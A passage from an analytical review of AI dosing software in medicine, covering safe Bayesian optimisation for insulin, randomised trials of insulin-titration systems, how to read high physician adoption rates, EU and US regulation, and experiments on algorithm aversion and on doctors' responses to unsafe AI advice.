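Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used a more direct constraint, the squared distance from the recorded dose. They trained two programs on 47,144 intensive-care stays, one only to reduce pain and the other also to prevent deaths up to 30 days after discharge.

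Both programs stayed close to the doctors' doses on average, but they differed for patients with many other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only program recommended more opioids than the doctors had given, while the other recommended less opioid and more propofol. Patients died slightly more often when their doctors had dosed more like the pain-only program (a correlation of 0.12) and less often when their doctors had dosed more like the other program (−0.32). These are only correlations, and sicker patients receive different doses for many reasons. But the two programs had the same kind of constraint, so programs constrained this way can agree closely with doctors on average and still recommend very different treatment for the most fragile patients.

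The constraint can also permit a dose that matches the average of past practice but is far from what an individual doctor would give. Suppose two patients look identical in the records. One doctor gave 4 mg of an opioid, and another gave 8 mg because the patient was in pain that the chart doesn't mention. The dose with the smallest total squared distance from these two is 6 mg, which neither doctor chose. If the next doctor proposes 4 mg, a program that follows past practice perfectly will recommend 50% more. If the program had to stay within 1 mg of that doctor's own dose, it could recommend at most 5 mg.

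The personal limit uses what this doctor knows about this patient. Past practice averages over many doctors, so a typing error or one doctor's odd habit has little influence on it.

Averaging doesn't remove habits that most doctors share. Romero-Hernández and Camara cite evidence that nearly 70% of intensive-care patients have unrecognised or undertreated pain. If so, a program that stays close to recorded doses will tend to undertreat pain too. Old records can also reflect habits that doctors have since dropped. The database used in this study and GLUCOSE covers admissions from 2008 to 2019, and a doctor today may follow newer guidelines.

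### Growing a set of safe doses

The other design starts with at least one dose believed to be safe and needs no history of what doctors did. It gives that dose, measures the result and works out which nearby doses must also be safe. Demirel, Celik and Tekin (2021), in *ESCADA*, applied this to the insulin that people with type 1 diabetes take before a meal. The aim was a glucose level near 112.5 mg/dl 150 minutes after the meal, and always between 70 and 180.

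ESCADA uses a Gaussian process, the same kind of model as in the lung cancer study, to predict glucose after each dose d. The prediction has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which give a lower and an upper confidence bound:

$$l(d)=\mu(d)-k\,\sigma(d),\qquad u(d)=\mu(d)+k\,\sigma(d)$$

A larger k makes the interval wider and the program more cautious. The program also needs a number L, the most that glucose could change with one unit of insulin. It adds a new dose d′ to the safe set if, for some dose d already in the set,

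$$l(d)-L|d-d'|\ge 70\quad\text{and}\quad u(d)+L|d-d'|\le 180$$

Suppose L is 20 mg/dl per unit, and a patient starts on 4 units:

| Dose tried | Predicted glucose after it | Doses this result makes safe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 140–160 | 3 to 5 units |
| 5 units | 120–140 | 3 to 7 units |
| 6 units | 100–120 | 4.5 to 7.5 units |

After 4 units, glucose could be as high as 160, which is 20 below the upper limit, so the program allows a change of one unit in either direction. The rule does not account for the fact that more insulin would lower glucose. This slows the search but does not make it less safe.

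Among the safe doses whose interval includes the target, ESCADA recommends the one whose predicted glucose is nearest the target. If no interval includes the target, it recommends the safe dose whose predicted glucose is most uncertain. In the example it soon settles at about 6 units, 50% above the starting dose. A 10% deviation limit would have capped the dose at 4.4 units. The starting dose affects the path to the final recommendation but doesn't limit how far that recommendation can move, as long as no unsafe doses lie in between.

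Demirel and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every recommended dose keeps glucose in range. The theorem requires a safe starting set for every meal and a large enough L. If the program assumes that L is 10 but glucose actually falls by 45 per unit, the first result in the table would allow 6 units, and glucose would drop from 150 to 60.

The theorem also requires very wide intervals. Its formula for k gives at least 236 after 15 recommendations at 95% confidence, even on a generous assumption about how little can be learned from the data. With intervals of 236 standard deviations, the program would reject almost any new dose. A usable program needs a much smaller k, which the proof does not cover.

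Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization*, also used Gaussian processes and confidence bounds, but their program tries to lower the glucose peak after a meal, and its only safety rule is that glucose must not fall below 70 mg/dl. To enforce this rule, the program adds −τ log s to the quantity it minimises, where s is the margin in mg/dl between the lower confidence bound and 70, and τ is a small positive weight. The term −log s is −2.3 when the margin is 10, 0 when it is 1 and +2.3 when it is 0.1. It rises without limit as the margin approaches zero, which keeps the lower bound away from 70.

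If no dose appears safe, the program recommends zero. Calling a starting dose "safe" is a medical judgement about which harms count, and zero is safe here only because the rule ignores high glucose. Under ESCADA's rule, zero would often be unsafe, since a meal without insulin can push glucose far above 180. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle suggest using their method for warfarin too, but a patient who gets no warfarin may have a stroke.

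### Results in simulated patients

Demirel and colleagues tested ESCADA on 30 virtual patients, with 30 meals each and 15 recommendations per meal. The starting dose came from a standard calculator that divides the carbohydrate in the meal by one personal factor and uses another to correct for current glucose. They tried the calculator with ordinary settings and with settings tuned by hand for each patient.

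| | Glucose too high | Glucose too low |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned calculator | 14.3% | 6.1% |
| ESCADA, starting from the untuned calculator | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Tuned calculator | 0% | 0.2% |
| ESCADA, starting from the tuned calculator | 0.2% | 0.07% |

ESCADA removed most of the untuned calculator's errors. But the tuned calculator, which did not learn from earlier doses, did better than ESCADA when ESCADA started from the untuned calculator. On these figures, a good starting dose helped more than the learning algorithm. ESCADA did bring average glucose closer to the target, to 116 compared with 124 for the tuned calculator.

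The study also compared ESCADA with "a clinician", identified in the acknowledgements as a clinical dietician, on five virtual adults. For each patient, she and ESCADA had the same 20 examples of a meal, a dose and the resulting glucose. She then chose doses for 20 new meals. She did slightly worse than the calculator, and ESCADA did considerably better than both.

One dietician can't represent clinicians in general. The task also suited the software, because it involved estimating a curve from a table of numbers, for simulated patients who follow equations and never fall ill or miscount their carbohydrates. The experiment compared the dietician with the program, so it doesn't show what would happen if the program started from her dose.

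Krishnamoorthy and Doyle simulated ten adults eating three meals a day for three weeks, or 630 meals. Glucose went just below 70 five times, in two patients, and never below 54, the threshold for a severe low. Their theorem gives a probability for each dose. If that probability were 95%, about 32 lows in 630 meals would be consistent with it, so the program did better than a 95% guarantee would require.

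### When the starting dose is unsafe

The safety theorems don't cover a starting set that includes an unsafe dose. Suppose a clinician declares 6 to 8 units safe, but 8 units would bring this patient's glucose down to 60. The program can recommend 8 units straight away, because it uses the confidence bounds to check only doses outside the starting set.

ESCADA's printed rule also never removes a dose from the set. After a bad result, the program will usually choose another dose, because the interval around 60 no longer includes the target. But 8 units stays in the set, and the program could choose it again to gather information. A designer could fix this by removing any dose whose interval lies outside the safe range.

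If every starting dose is unsafe, the program should get stuck. For example, if the only starting dose leads to a glucose level of 200, and the program estimates this accurately, the upper bound is already over 180 before the program adds anything for distance, so no neighbouring dose can pass the test. Yet in the three such cases that Demirel and colleagues plotted, the program moved to safe doses after several attempts, so their software may be more flexible than the printed rule.

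The untuned calculator's results show the same recovery on a larger scale. However, ESCADA learned from doses the virtual patients had already taken, so a real patient could have been harmed before the program had enough results to correct the dose.

### Tests on people

Few of these methods have reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies that applied reinforcement learning to records and found only three with a prospective trial in people. Those trials involved insulin for type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. Forty-five of the 50 studies relied entirely on previously collected data.

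In anaesthesia, *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* tabulates three reinforcement-learning studies, including two from 2025, and labels all of them simulations. The label is wrong for the study by Cai and colleagues, which used hospital records. An earlier reinforcement-learning controller for propofol was tested in healthy volunteers, and *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* reports that it was more accurate and stable than the conventional technique.

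There is stronger evidence for automatic propofol controllers that do not learn from records. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* reports a randomised trial with 120 children, in which the controller adjusted the infusion according to an index of brain activity. Children in the automatic group spent 79.9% of the maintenance phase at an adequate depth of anaesthesia, compared with 73.6% under manual control. Such a controller can correct itself within minutes because it measures the effect it is meant to produce, a measurement that the program of Cai and colleagues lacked.

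Work on safe sets continues, mostly in simulation. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) compares outcomes instead of doses. In its example, a new blood-pressure drug must work at least as well as standard care, within a set tolerance, in 99% of treatments. This would allow a very different dose as long as the patient did no worse, but the program can only estimate what standard care would have achieved. *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space* (November 2026) personalises drug doses for simulated patients only, and its authors warn against treating its safety constraints as clinical guarantees.

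One project, *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), has used safe Bayesian optimisation on a real patient, to choose settings for electrical stimulation of the spinal cord rather than drug doses. The program considered only settings consistent with clinical experience, and the patient and therapists scored the safety of each one. Each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds, so the therapists could stop after a bad setting, whereas an insulin dose keeps working for hours after the injection.

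## Insulin doses confirmed by a doctor

Insulin dosing has the strongest clinical evidence in this field, including randomised trials comparing the software with specialist doctors. Usually the software calculates a dose and a doctor reviews it without first proposing their own.

### A trial against senior specialists

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested a program called iNCDSS on 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in Shanghai. The patients were in hospital because their diabetes was poorly controlled. Their mean HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over the past few months, was 9.0%.

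Endocrinologists chose a type of insulin for each patient, who then received it for a full day. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 patients to the software and 74 to three senior physicians, each with more than ten years' experience. For the next five days, the software used the records of the patients in its group to calculate their insulin doses for the following 24 hours. Doctors reviewed and confirmed these doses on their morning rounds. In the other group, the senior physicians chose the doses.

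Doctors in both groups used finger-prick readings. The patients also wore a glucose sensor, but neither they nor the doctors saw its data during the trial. The main outcome, measured by the sensor, was time in range, the share of the day that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dl.

| | iNCDSS | Senior physicians | Estimated difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0) |
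| Time at 181–250 mg/dl | 15.7% | 18.2% | −2.5 points (−6.3 to 1.3) |
| Time at 54–70 mg/dl | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 points (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Glucose before breakfast | 131 mg/dl | 142 mg/dl | −10.9 mg/dl (−21.0 to −0.8) |
| Median daily insulin | 27.2 units | 30.2 units | −5.4 units (−9.3 to −1.6) |

Doctors adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. That is about two recommendations per patient per day.

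The lower glucose before breakfast was statistically significant, but it was one of more than a dozen secondary outcomes, which the researchers treated as exploratory. No patient in either group had a finger-prick reading below 40 mg/dl. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because zero events in 75 patients is compatible with a true risk of up to about 4% per five-day stay. The trial also excluded patients with severe kidney disease, severe infections or planned surgery, whose insulin needs can change quickly.

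### What "non-inferior" means here

The trial was designed to show that time in range with the software was less than 6 percentage points (86 minutes a day) below that with the senior physicians. It met this criterion, because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was −2.7, above the limit of −6. The interval includes zero, so the trial did not show that the software was better. The results are compatible with anything from 39 minutes less in range each day with the software to 115 minutes more.

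Time in range varied more than the researchers had expected, with a standard deviation between 16 and 17 points instead of 12. This widened the interval to about 5.35 points on either side of the estimate, so the software would have failed if its patients had spent just 0.7 points less time in range than the physicians' patients. If the software and the physicians were equal, a trial with this much variation would pass only about 60% of the time, rather than the planned 80%.

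The margin is also valid only if a specialist's daily adjustments improve the result by clearly more than 6 points. If leaving the doses unchanged would have worsened the result by only 4 points, a program that did nothing could have passed a large enough trial. Specialists' adjustments probably do improve the result by more than 6 points in patients with an HbA1c of 9%, but the trial had no group with unchanged doses to confirm it.

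Software that matches senior endocrinologists would still be useful, since many wards don't have one. Where they do, it could save the specialist's time. Ten doctors who used the software rated it 4.2 out of 5 for saving time, but the article reports no measurement of the time saved.

### Why the lower insulin dose disappeared

The two groups' insulin doses did not differ significantly once the researchers accounted for each patient's starting dose. Without that adjustment, the software appeared to achieve the same control with less insulin, but the groups had started from different doses.

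Suppose the software's patients start on 25 units a day and the physicians' patients on 30, and both groups' doses rise by 2 units. The software's patients end on 27 units and the physicians' on 32, a 5-unit difference that was there at the start. Adjusting for the starting dose compares patients who began at the same level, which reduces the difference in this example to zero.

Random assignment can leave such an imbalance in a trial of 149 people. The researchers balanced the groups by hospital and HbA1c, but not by insulin dose. Before the trial, 60% of patients in the software group had used insulin, compared with 72% in the physician group, which may partly explain the different starting doses.

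The program calculated each updated insulin regimen from the patient's existing one, so its first recommendation built on a prescription that doctors had already chosen. This differs from starting with the clinician's proposal, h, because after the first day the existing regimen already included the software's own changes.

### A program that learns partly by copying doctors

*Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test of iNCDSS. Several of the same researchers also worked on RL-DITR, a separately published system whose workings are easier to follow. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained RL-DITR on the records of 12,981 hospital patients (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023).

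RL-DITR has two parts. A patient model predicts how glucose will respond to a dose, and a policy model chooses the dose. The program divides the day into seven periods: before and after each meal, and bedtime. To plan the next day, it does the following:

1. The policy model suggests insulin doses of between 1 and 40 units for the first period.
2. The patient model predicts the patient's condition after each dose.
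3. The policy model suggests the next doses on the basis of that prediction, and so on through all seven periods.
4. The program keeps the ten most promising sequences as it goes, and recommends the one with the highest predicted total reward.

The reward depends on glucose, but the printed formula would give the lowest reward, −1, at almost any normal reading, presumably because of a misplaced bracket. With the bracket in its usual place, the reward is 1 at about 112 mg/dl, close to 0 at 180, and −1 below 70. It also falls to −1 at about 219 mg/dl and can't go lower, so reducing a patient's glucose from 400 to 250 would not increase the immediate reward.

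Past practice enters through the training error, which has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{records}}+\varepsilon_1L_{\text{simulated}}+\varepsilon_2L_{\text{doctor}}$$

The first two terms reward doses that lead to good glucose levels, in the old records and in the patient model's simulations. The third penalises the difference between the program's dose and the doctor's. The researchers set both weights to 1. A higher ε₂ would keep the program's doses closer to the doctors' past doses, much like the penalties in the propofol and sedation studies. The penalty applies only during training, so once the program is in use, nothing limits how far its dose may be from what the patient's own doctor would give.

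Keeping the software's dose close to the clinician's is useful because the patient model is not very precise. Its glucose predictions for new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data were off by an average of 38 mg/dl, about a third of the width of the target range.

### An average error of about one unit

On old records, RL-DITR's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units, and by 1.20 units at another hospital. Part of the training rewarded the program for copying doctors, so the small differences show that it learned to do so. They don't show that the doses were right, although Wang and colleagues present them as accuracy.

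A comparison with experts is more informative. Three specialists agreed on doses for 40 past patients, and the researchers measured how far the program and 15 other doctors were from those doses:

| | Average difference from the experts |
|---|---|
| Junior doctors (1–3 years' experience) | 1.46 units |
| Intermediate doctors (4–7 years) | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Senior doctors (8–20 years) | 0.95 units |

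The program did better than the less experienced doctors, but the experts worked at Zhongshan Hospital, which had also supplied training data, so some of the agreement may reflect that hospital's usual practice. In a separate blinded comparison using patients from another hospital, experts preferred the program's plan to the treating doctor's in 64% of cases, and in 66% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.

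Wang and colleagues then tried RL-DITR on 16 hospital patients for up to five days. Average daily glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dl between the first and last 24 hours, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. No patient had severe hypoglycemia. But the trial had no control group, and doctors had admitted these patients to improve their glucose. Hospital meals and ordinary insulin adjustments would probably have brought a large improvement without RL-DITR.

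Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. The screen offered only "adopt" and "reject", with no option to move partway toward the recommended dose. If the program recommended 14 units to a doctor who preferred 12, adopting the dose was probably easier than rejecting it over a difference of 2 units. The radiation oncologists could enter any dose, so partial changes appeared in their data.

### Trials with other systems

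*Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (2020) reports on an earlier, six-month trial of DreaMed Advisor, which recommends changes to insulin pump settings. The researchers randomly assigned 108 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 10 to 21, to adjustments every three weeks, guided either by the software or by physicians at specialised academic centres.

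Time in range was 50.2% with the software and 51.6% with the physicians, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. The software was non-inferior on this measure and on the share of readings below 54 mg/dl. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference in time in range from roughly 6 points worse with the software to 3 points better. Three severe events occurred, all in the physicians' group, which would happen by chance one time in eight if both groups faced the same risk.

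NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020), a press release from the research group, highlights a significant fall in HbA1c of 0.32 points with the software. The fall with physicians was 0.19 points and not significant. This difference does not show that the software did better, because the confidence intervals for the two changes overlap almost completely.

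One would expect similar results if the software reasons much as specialists do. In Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020), Weinzimer, one of the investigators, said that the software analyses glucose patterns in a similar way to a health care provider, using expert knowledge and study data. Patients in the software group took about 3 units a day more insulin in individual doses such as those for meals, but total daily insulin did not differ significantly between the groups.

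In most of the more recent trials, doctors did not confirm each dose. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) includes seven randomised trials from a search up to July 2026, but not the DreaMed trial. Doctors confirmed each dose only in the iNCDSS trial. Of the other six, three tested automatic control of insulin pumps and three tested systems that advised patients directly.

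Two of the advice systems, ABC4D and PEPPER, learned from a patient's earlier meals to improve the mealtime dose. Neither significantly increased time in range compared with an ordinary dose calculator. Patients accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and were more likely to reduce ABC4D's doses. PEPPER also had safety limits, which restricted a median of 5% of each patient's recommendations. These limits were part of a randomised trial, but both groups' results also reflect the rest of the system, so the effect of the limits alone is unknown.

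The third system used a voice assistant to adjust long-acting insulin at home, following rules approved by clinicians. Patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Their dose was adjusted an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6 under standard care. The improvement may therefore have come from adjusting the dose more often rather than calculating it better.

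A 2025 trial that the review did not include, *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, found a benefit from weekly advice through an app. In the trial, 84 people with type 1 diabetes used either the app or a calculator that did not adapt to them. HbA1c fell by 0.40 points more with the app (95% interval 0.05 to 0.75). A fixed calculator is easier to outperform than a senior endocrinologist, so this result does not mean that the app is better than iNCDSS or DreaMed.

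### What 752 adoptions out of 760 can mean

Ying and colleagues describe the 98.9% adoption rate as a sign that doctors widely accepted the advice. Doctors may well have adopted the doses because they were good, but it might also be because they would have prescribed almost the same doses anyway, or because confirming the software's dose had become routine.

Suppose the software recommends 14 units and the doctor confirms 14. The hospital's record would be the same in all of these cases:

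| Doctor's own dose, if asked first | Best dose for the patient | Effect of the software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 14 units | It corrected the doctor |
| 14 units | 14 units | It changed nothing |
| 10 units | 10 units | The doctor gave up a better dose |

Recording h would let the researchers separate the second case from the other two. To tell the first from the third, they would also need evidence about which dose was better.

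Doctors probably adopted the recommendations so often largely because the doses were close to what they would have given anyway. RL-DITR's doses were typically within about a unit of the ones doctors gave. If iNCDSS behaves similarly, a doctor planning to give 13 units would often see 12 or 14 and have little reason to object. CURATE.AI's 97% rate may also partly reflect recommendations that were easy to accept.

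Agreement may not fully explain why doctors accepted so many of RL-DITR's doses. In the comparison with experts, about 19% of its doses were more than 20% away from the experts' dose or changed the dose in a different direction. In the 16-patient trial, doctors rejected only about 10%. If the share of doses that experts would have questioned was the same in the trial, doctors adopted around half of them. That isn't necessarily over-reliance, because the experts could be wrong, and even the senior doctors often disagreed with them.

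Doctors may also become more willing to accept the same advice over time. Before the 16-patient trial, three endocrinologists reviewed 40 of RL-DITR's plans, then repeated the review after working with the system for at least two weeks. The adoption rate rose to 77.5% the second time. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust. The plans apparently hadn't changed, so better recommendations can't explain it. The doctors may have learned that the program was reliable or begun reviewing the plans less closely.

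Being in a trial also encourages doctors to accept the software's doses. Doctors in the iNCDSS group knew that the study was testing those doses, so they had a reason to follow one they considered acceptable even if they would have chosen another. On an ordinary ward they might override the software more often, or less often because nobody would be recording their decisions.

Because doctors changed only eight recommendations, the trial's main result, 76.4% time in range, mostly reflects the software's own doses, not the doctors' corrections. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the value of the doctors' review, because those eight changes could have prevented serious harm or made no difference. The article does not report what the doctors prescribed instead.

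The eight refusals also mean that the review caught at most eight errors. If 3% of the recommendations (about 23) had been seriously wrong, at least 15 of those would have reached patients. The good results suggest that serious errors were rarer than that. But when serious errors are rare, doctors get little practice at spotting them.

To test whether doctors confirm doses out of routine, researchers could show them a recommendation based on another patient's glucose readings and count how many confirm it. They would have to use simulated patients or cancel the order before it reached a nurse.

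### What the law requires of the review

Neither US guidance nor the EU AI Act requires doctors to record their own dose before seeing the software's. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which programs avoid regulation as medical devices. One condition is that professionals must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Many insulin programs would still fail other conditions because they analyse continuous glucose readings or give a specific treatment directive. The FDA regulates such programs as devices, and this guidance doesn't set out how a doctor must review their doses. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance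 and override the output. Those obligations don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) sets a date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and a separate date for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force and the new deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the European Commission may also limit the Act's application where medical-device law already has similar requirements.

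### A trial that could separate the explanations

A better trial would have three groups: the model alone, the model within a deviation limit, and the clinician alone. It would collect the same information in all three:

1. Each morning, the doctor examines the patient and enters a dose, h, without seeing the software's output.
2. The software calculates its own dose, m, without using that morning's h.
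3. The patient receives the dose that belongs to their group.
4. An independent doctor can stop any dose that looks dangerous. The researchers record each stop and still analyse the patient in the original group.

Suppose the clinician's dose, h, is 12 units, the model's dose, m, is 16, and the deviation limit, b, is 2. The patient would receive 16 units in the model group, 14 in the limited group and 12 in the clinician group. Comparing the model and clinician groups would show whose doses work better. The limited group would show how much of any benefit remains with the limit or, if the model's doses are worse, how much harm the limit prevents.

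Recording both doses for everyone would also show how often they differed. If h and m were within a unit of each other for 90% of patients, close agreement would be enough to explain most of the adoption seen in earlier trials. If large gaps were common, the researchers could compare the groups using just the patients who had them. They should define the gap by the first morning's doses, because the doctor's later proposals will depend on the doses the patient has already received and how they responded. In the model group, those proposals will no longer be independent of the software.

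Comparing these three groups tests the doses but not the doctor's review. A fourth group could test the review by using the iNCDSS arrangement, except that the doctor would enter h before seeing m and choosing the final dose. If patients in this group did better than those in the model group, the review would be helping. If the doctors accepted nearly every model dose, including those far from their own, and patients for whom the two doses differed widely did worse than in the clinician group, that would be strong evidence of over-reliance.

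Entering h first might change how doctors respond, since people may defend a number they have already written down. The researchers could check this by asking a random half of the doctors in the fourth group for h. If adoption fell from 99% to 85% among those who entered a dose, the high rate in the earlier trials would be partly due to doctors not having been asked for their own dose.

The trial would need to be much larger than the existing ones. If time in range varied as much as in the iNCDSS trial, detecting a 3-percentage-point difference between two groups would take about 480 patients in each, and more if limiting the dose changes made the difference smaller. The trial should also last longer than five days, so that the doctors have time to develop a routine.

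Collecting independent doses from physicians is feasible. *Comparison of Insulin Dose Adjustments Made by Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support Systems* (2022) describes a survey in which 20 physicians recommended adjustments for 17 past cases. The researchers compared these recommendations with one another and with a program's. Doing this every morning with current patients is harder. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-powered mealtime insulin dose-assisted decision-making system*, a trial registration, still describes the older comparison, in which physicians supervise an algorithm in one group and choose the doses themselves in the other.

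## Whether control over the final number makes people trust a model

The sepsis optimiser's developers expected doctors to trust software that stays near their own order, but did not test this. Psychologists have tested a related claim, that people will accept an imperfect model if they keep some control over its output.

"Trust" can mean at least three things here. Stated trust is what people say about a model. Use is how far the model changes what they do. Justified use means following the model when its number is better than one's own and refusing when it is worse. Stated trust can be high when use is low, as with the radiation oncologist who gave ARCliDS full marks for trust but changed none of the lung doses. The near-total adoption of insulin doses in the iNCDSS trial shows use, but not whether it was justified. To measure justified use, researchers need to know the right dose, and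 they rarely do.

### Forecasts that people could adjust

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three main experiments on forecasting. Participants predicted real high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. They could also use a statistical model's forecasts, which the researchers said were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned participants more money.

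The first experiment had 288 participants, each making 20 forecasts. One group had to choose in advance between using only the model's forecasts and only their own, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely, and 73% chose it. A fourth group saw every forecast and could use it as they liked.

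The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the limit:

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Having some control affected whether people chose the model, but the number who chose it did not differ significantly between the three limits. A change of 2 percentiles can't do much to reduce an average error of 17.5, so the control in that group was close to symbolic. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that an even smaller limit might have put people off, and a larger one might have attracted more.

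Participants with some control made more accurate forecasts, but mainly because more of them used the model. The third experiment, with 818 people, shows this more clearly because the researchers assigned the method in its first round. People who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged were significantly more accurate than those who could change them freely. People who could change them by at most 10 percentiles fell in between.

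In the second round, people chose their own method. The average error was 24.5 percentiles for those who relied on their own forecasts, 20.3 for those who adjusted the model freely, 17.9 for those who adjusted it within the limit and 18.2 for those who used it unchanged. People who choose different methods may differ in other ways, but the researchers also varied whether the adjustable option came with a limit, and people offered the limited version did better.

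More use of a model is not always an improvement. If the model's average error is 18.2 percentiles and people's own is 24.5, raising the model's use from 47% to 68% lowers the average error by about 1.3 percentiles. If the model were the worse forecaster by the same margin, the same rise in use would increase the average error by about 1.3 percentiles. The experiments did not include a model that was worse than its users, so they can't show whether a little control would also make people accept a worse model.

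Control also raised stated trust. People who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round were more satisfied with the process and thought better of the model relative to themselves. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had no control in the first. Part of this difference may be because the people without control had made no forecasts of their own and so had not seen their own errors.

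The effect also appeared with human forecasts. In an additional experiment, the researchers offered some people an earlier participant's forecasts instead of the model's. Being able to adjust these by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%. For the model's forecasts, the share rose from 46% to 69%.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in a different task, predicting how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. Of the participants who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. The study was preregistered and had 280 participants.

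Half of the participants also saw graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day. This made little difference: 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose.

### The experiments limited the person, not the model

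In these experiments, the final number had to stay close to the model's. With a deviation limit of the kind used in the sepsis optimiser, the recommendation has to stay close to the clinician's. Suppose a doctor wants to give 12 units of insulin, the limit is 2 units, and the doctor uses all the freedom available in the first design and accepts the recommendation in the second:

| Model's dose | Final dose if the doctor may change the model's dose by 2 | Final dose if the model may change the doctor's dose by 2 |
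|---|---|---|
| 16 units | 14 units | 14 units |
| 30 units | 28 units | 14 units |
| 120 units | 118 units | 14 units |

The two designs give the same result when the person's number and the model's are close, but when they are far apart, one design guards against the person's mistakes and the other against the model's. Limiting the person made sense for the test scores because the model was the better forecaster and a bad forecast cost a few cents or dollars. In a hospital, the same rule would stop a doctor from correcting a tenfold error by the software. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may not improve accuracy when people have important information that the model lacks, as doctors often do.

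The large increases in use also came from comparing some control with none. Doctors using dosing software can normally enter whatever dose they like, so they already have more control than most of the participants did. A deviation limit reduces how much they have to override but doesn't give them any more control.

After the first round of the third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts freely were about as satisfied and confident as people who could adjust them only within a limit. So the forecasting experiments support leaving people some control over the result, but they provide no evidence that limiting the model would make people trust it more.

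### How far advice moves doses in intensive care

The group behind the AI Clinician has studied how doctors respond to this kind of advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 computer-based cases each. For every patient, the doctor chose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. After four practice cases, the doctors saw either the patient's data alone or the data with one of three additions. The researchers compared the doses with those of doctors who saw the same patient's data alone:

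| Addition | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that other doctors had given similar patients | 70 | 0.04 |
| The AI Clinician's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| The AI Clinician's dose with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

A difference of 90 ml an hour would add up to about 2.2 litres over a day. The software's dose had a statistically significant effect, unlike other doctors' doses. But the two effects differed by only 20 ml an hour, with wide variation between cases, so this is weak evidence that software influences doctors more than colleagues do. Because the study counted both increases and decreases as positive differences, chance variation between the groups of doctors may account for part of the 90 ml.

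The explanation made no measurable difference. The software had assigned each patient to a group, and the explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient most resembled a typical member. Several doctors commented that these measurements made little physiological sense, so a better explanation might have had more effect.

The doctors' stated views were a poor guide to their behaviour. Their prescriptions had changed after they saw the software's advice, but they gave lukewarm ratings when asked afterwards how likely they were to use such a system. Trainees averaged 2.55 out of 5 and senior doctors 2.16. Neither the doctors' general attitude to AI nor their rating of the explanations significantly predicted how close their doses came to the software's.

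### Stopping an unsafe dose and still moving towards it

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors respond to dangerous advice. Thirty-eight doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock intensive-care room, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose doses, saw a recommendation and chose again. The researchers had invented the recommendations, which for two of the six patients gave far too high or far too low a dose of at least one drug.

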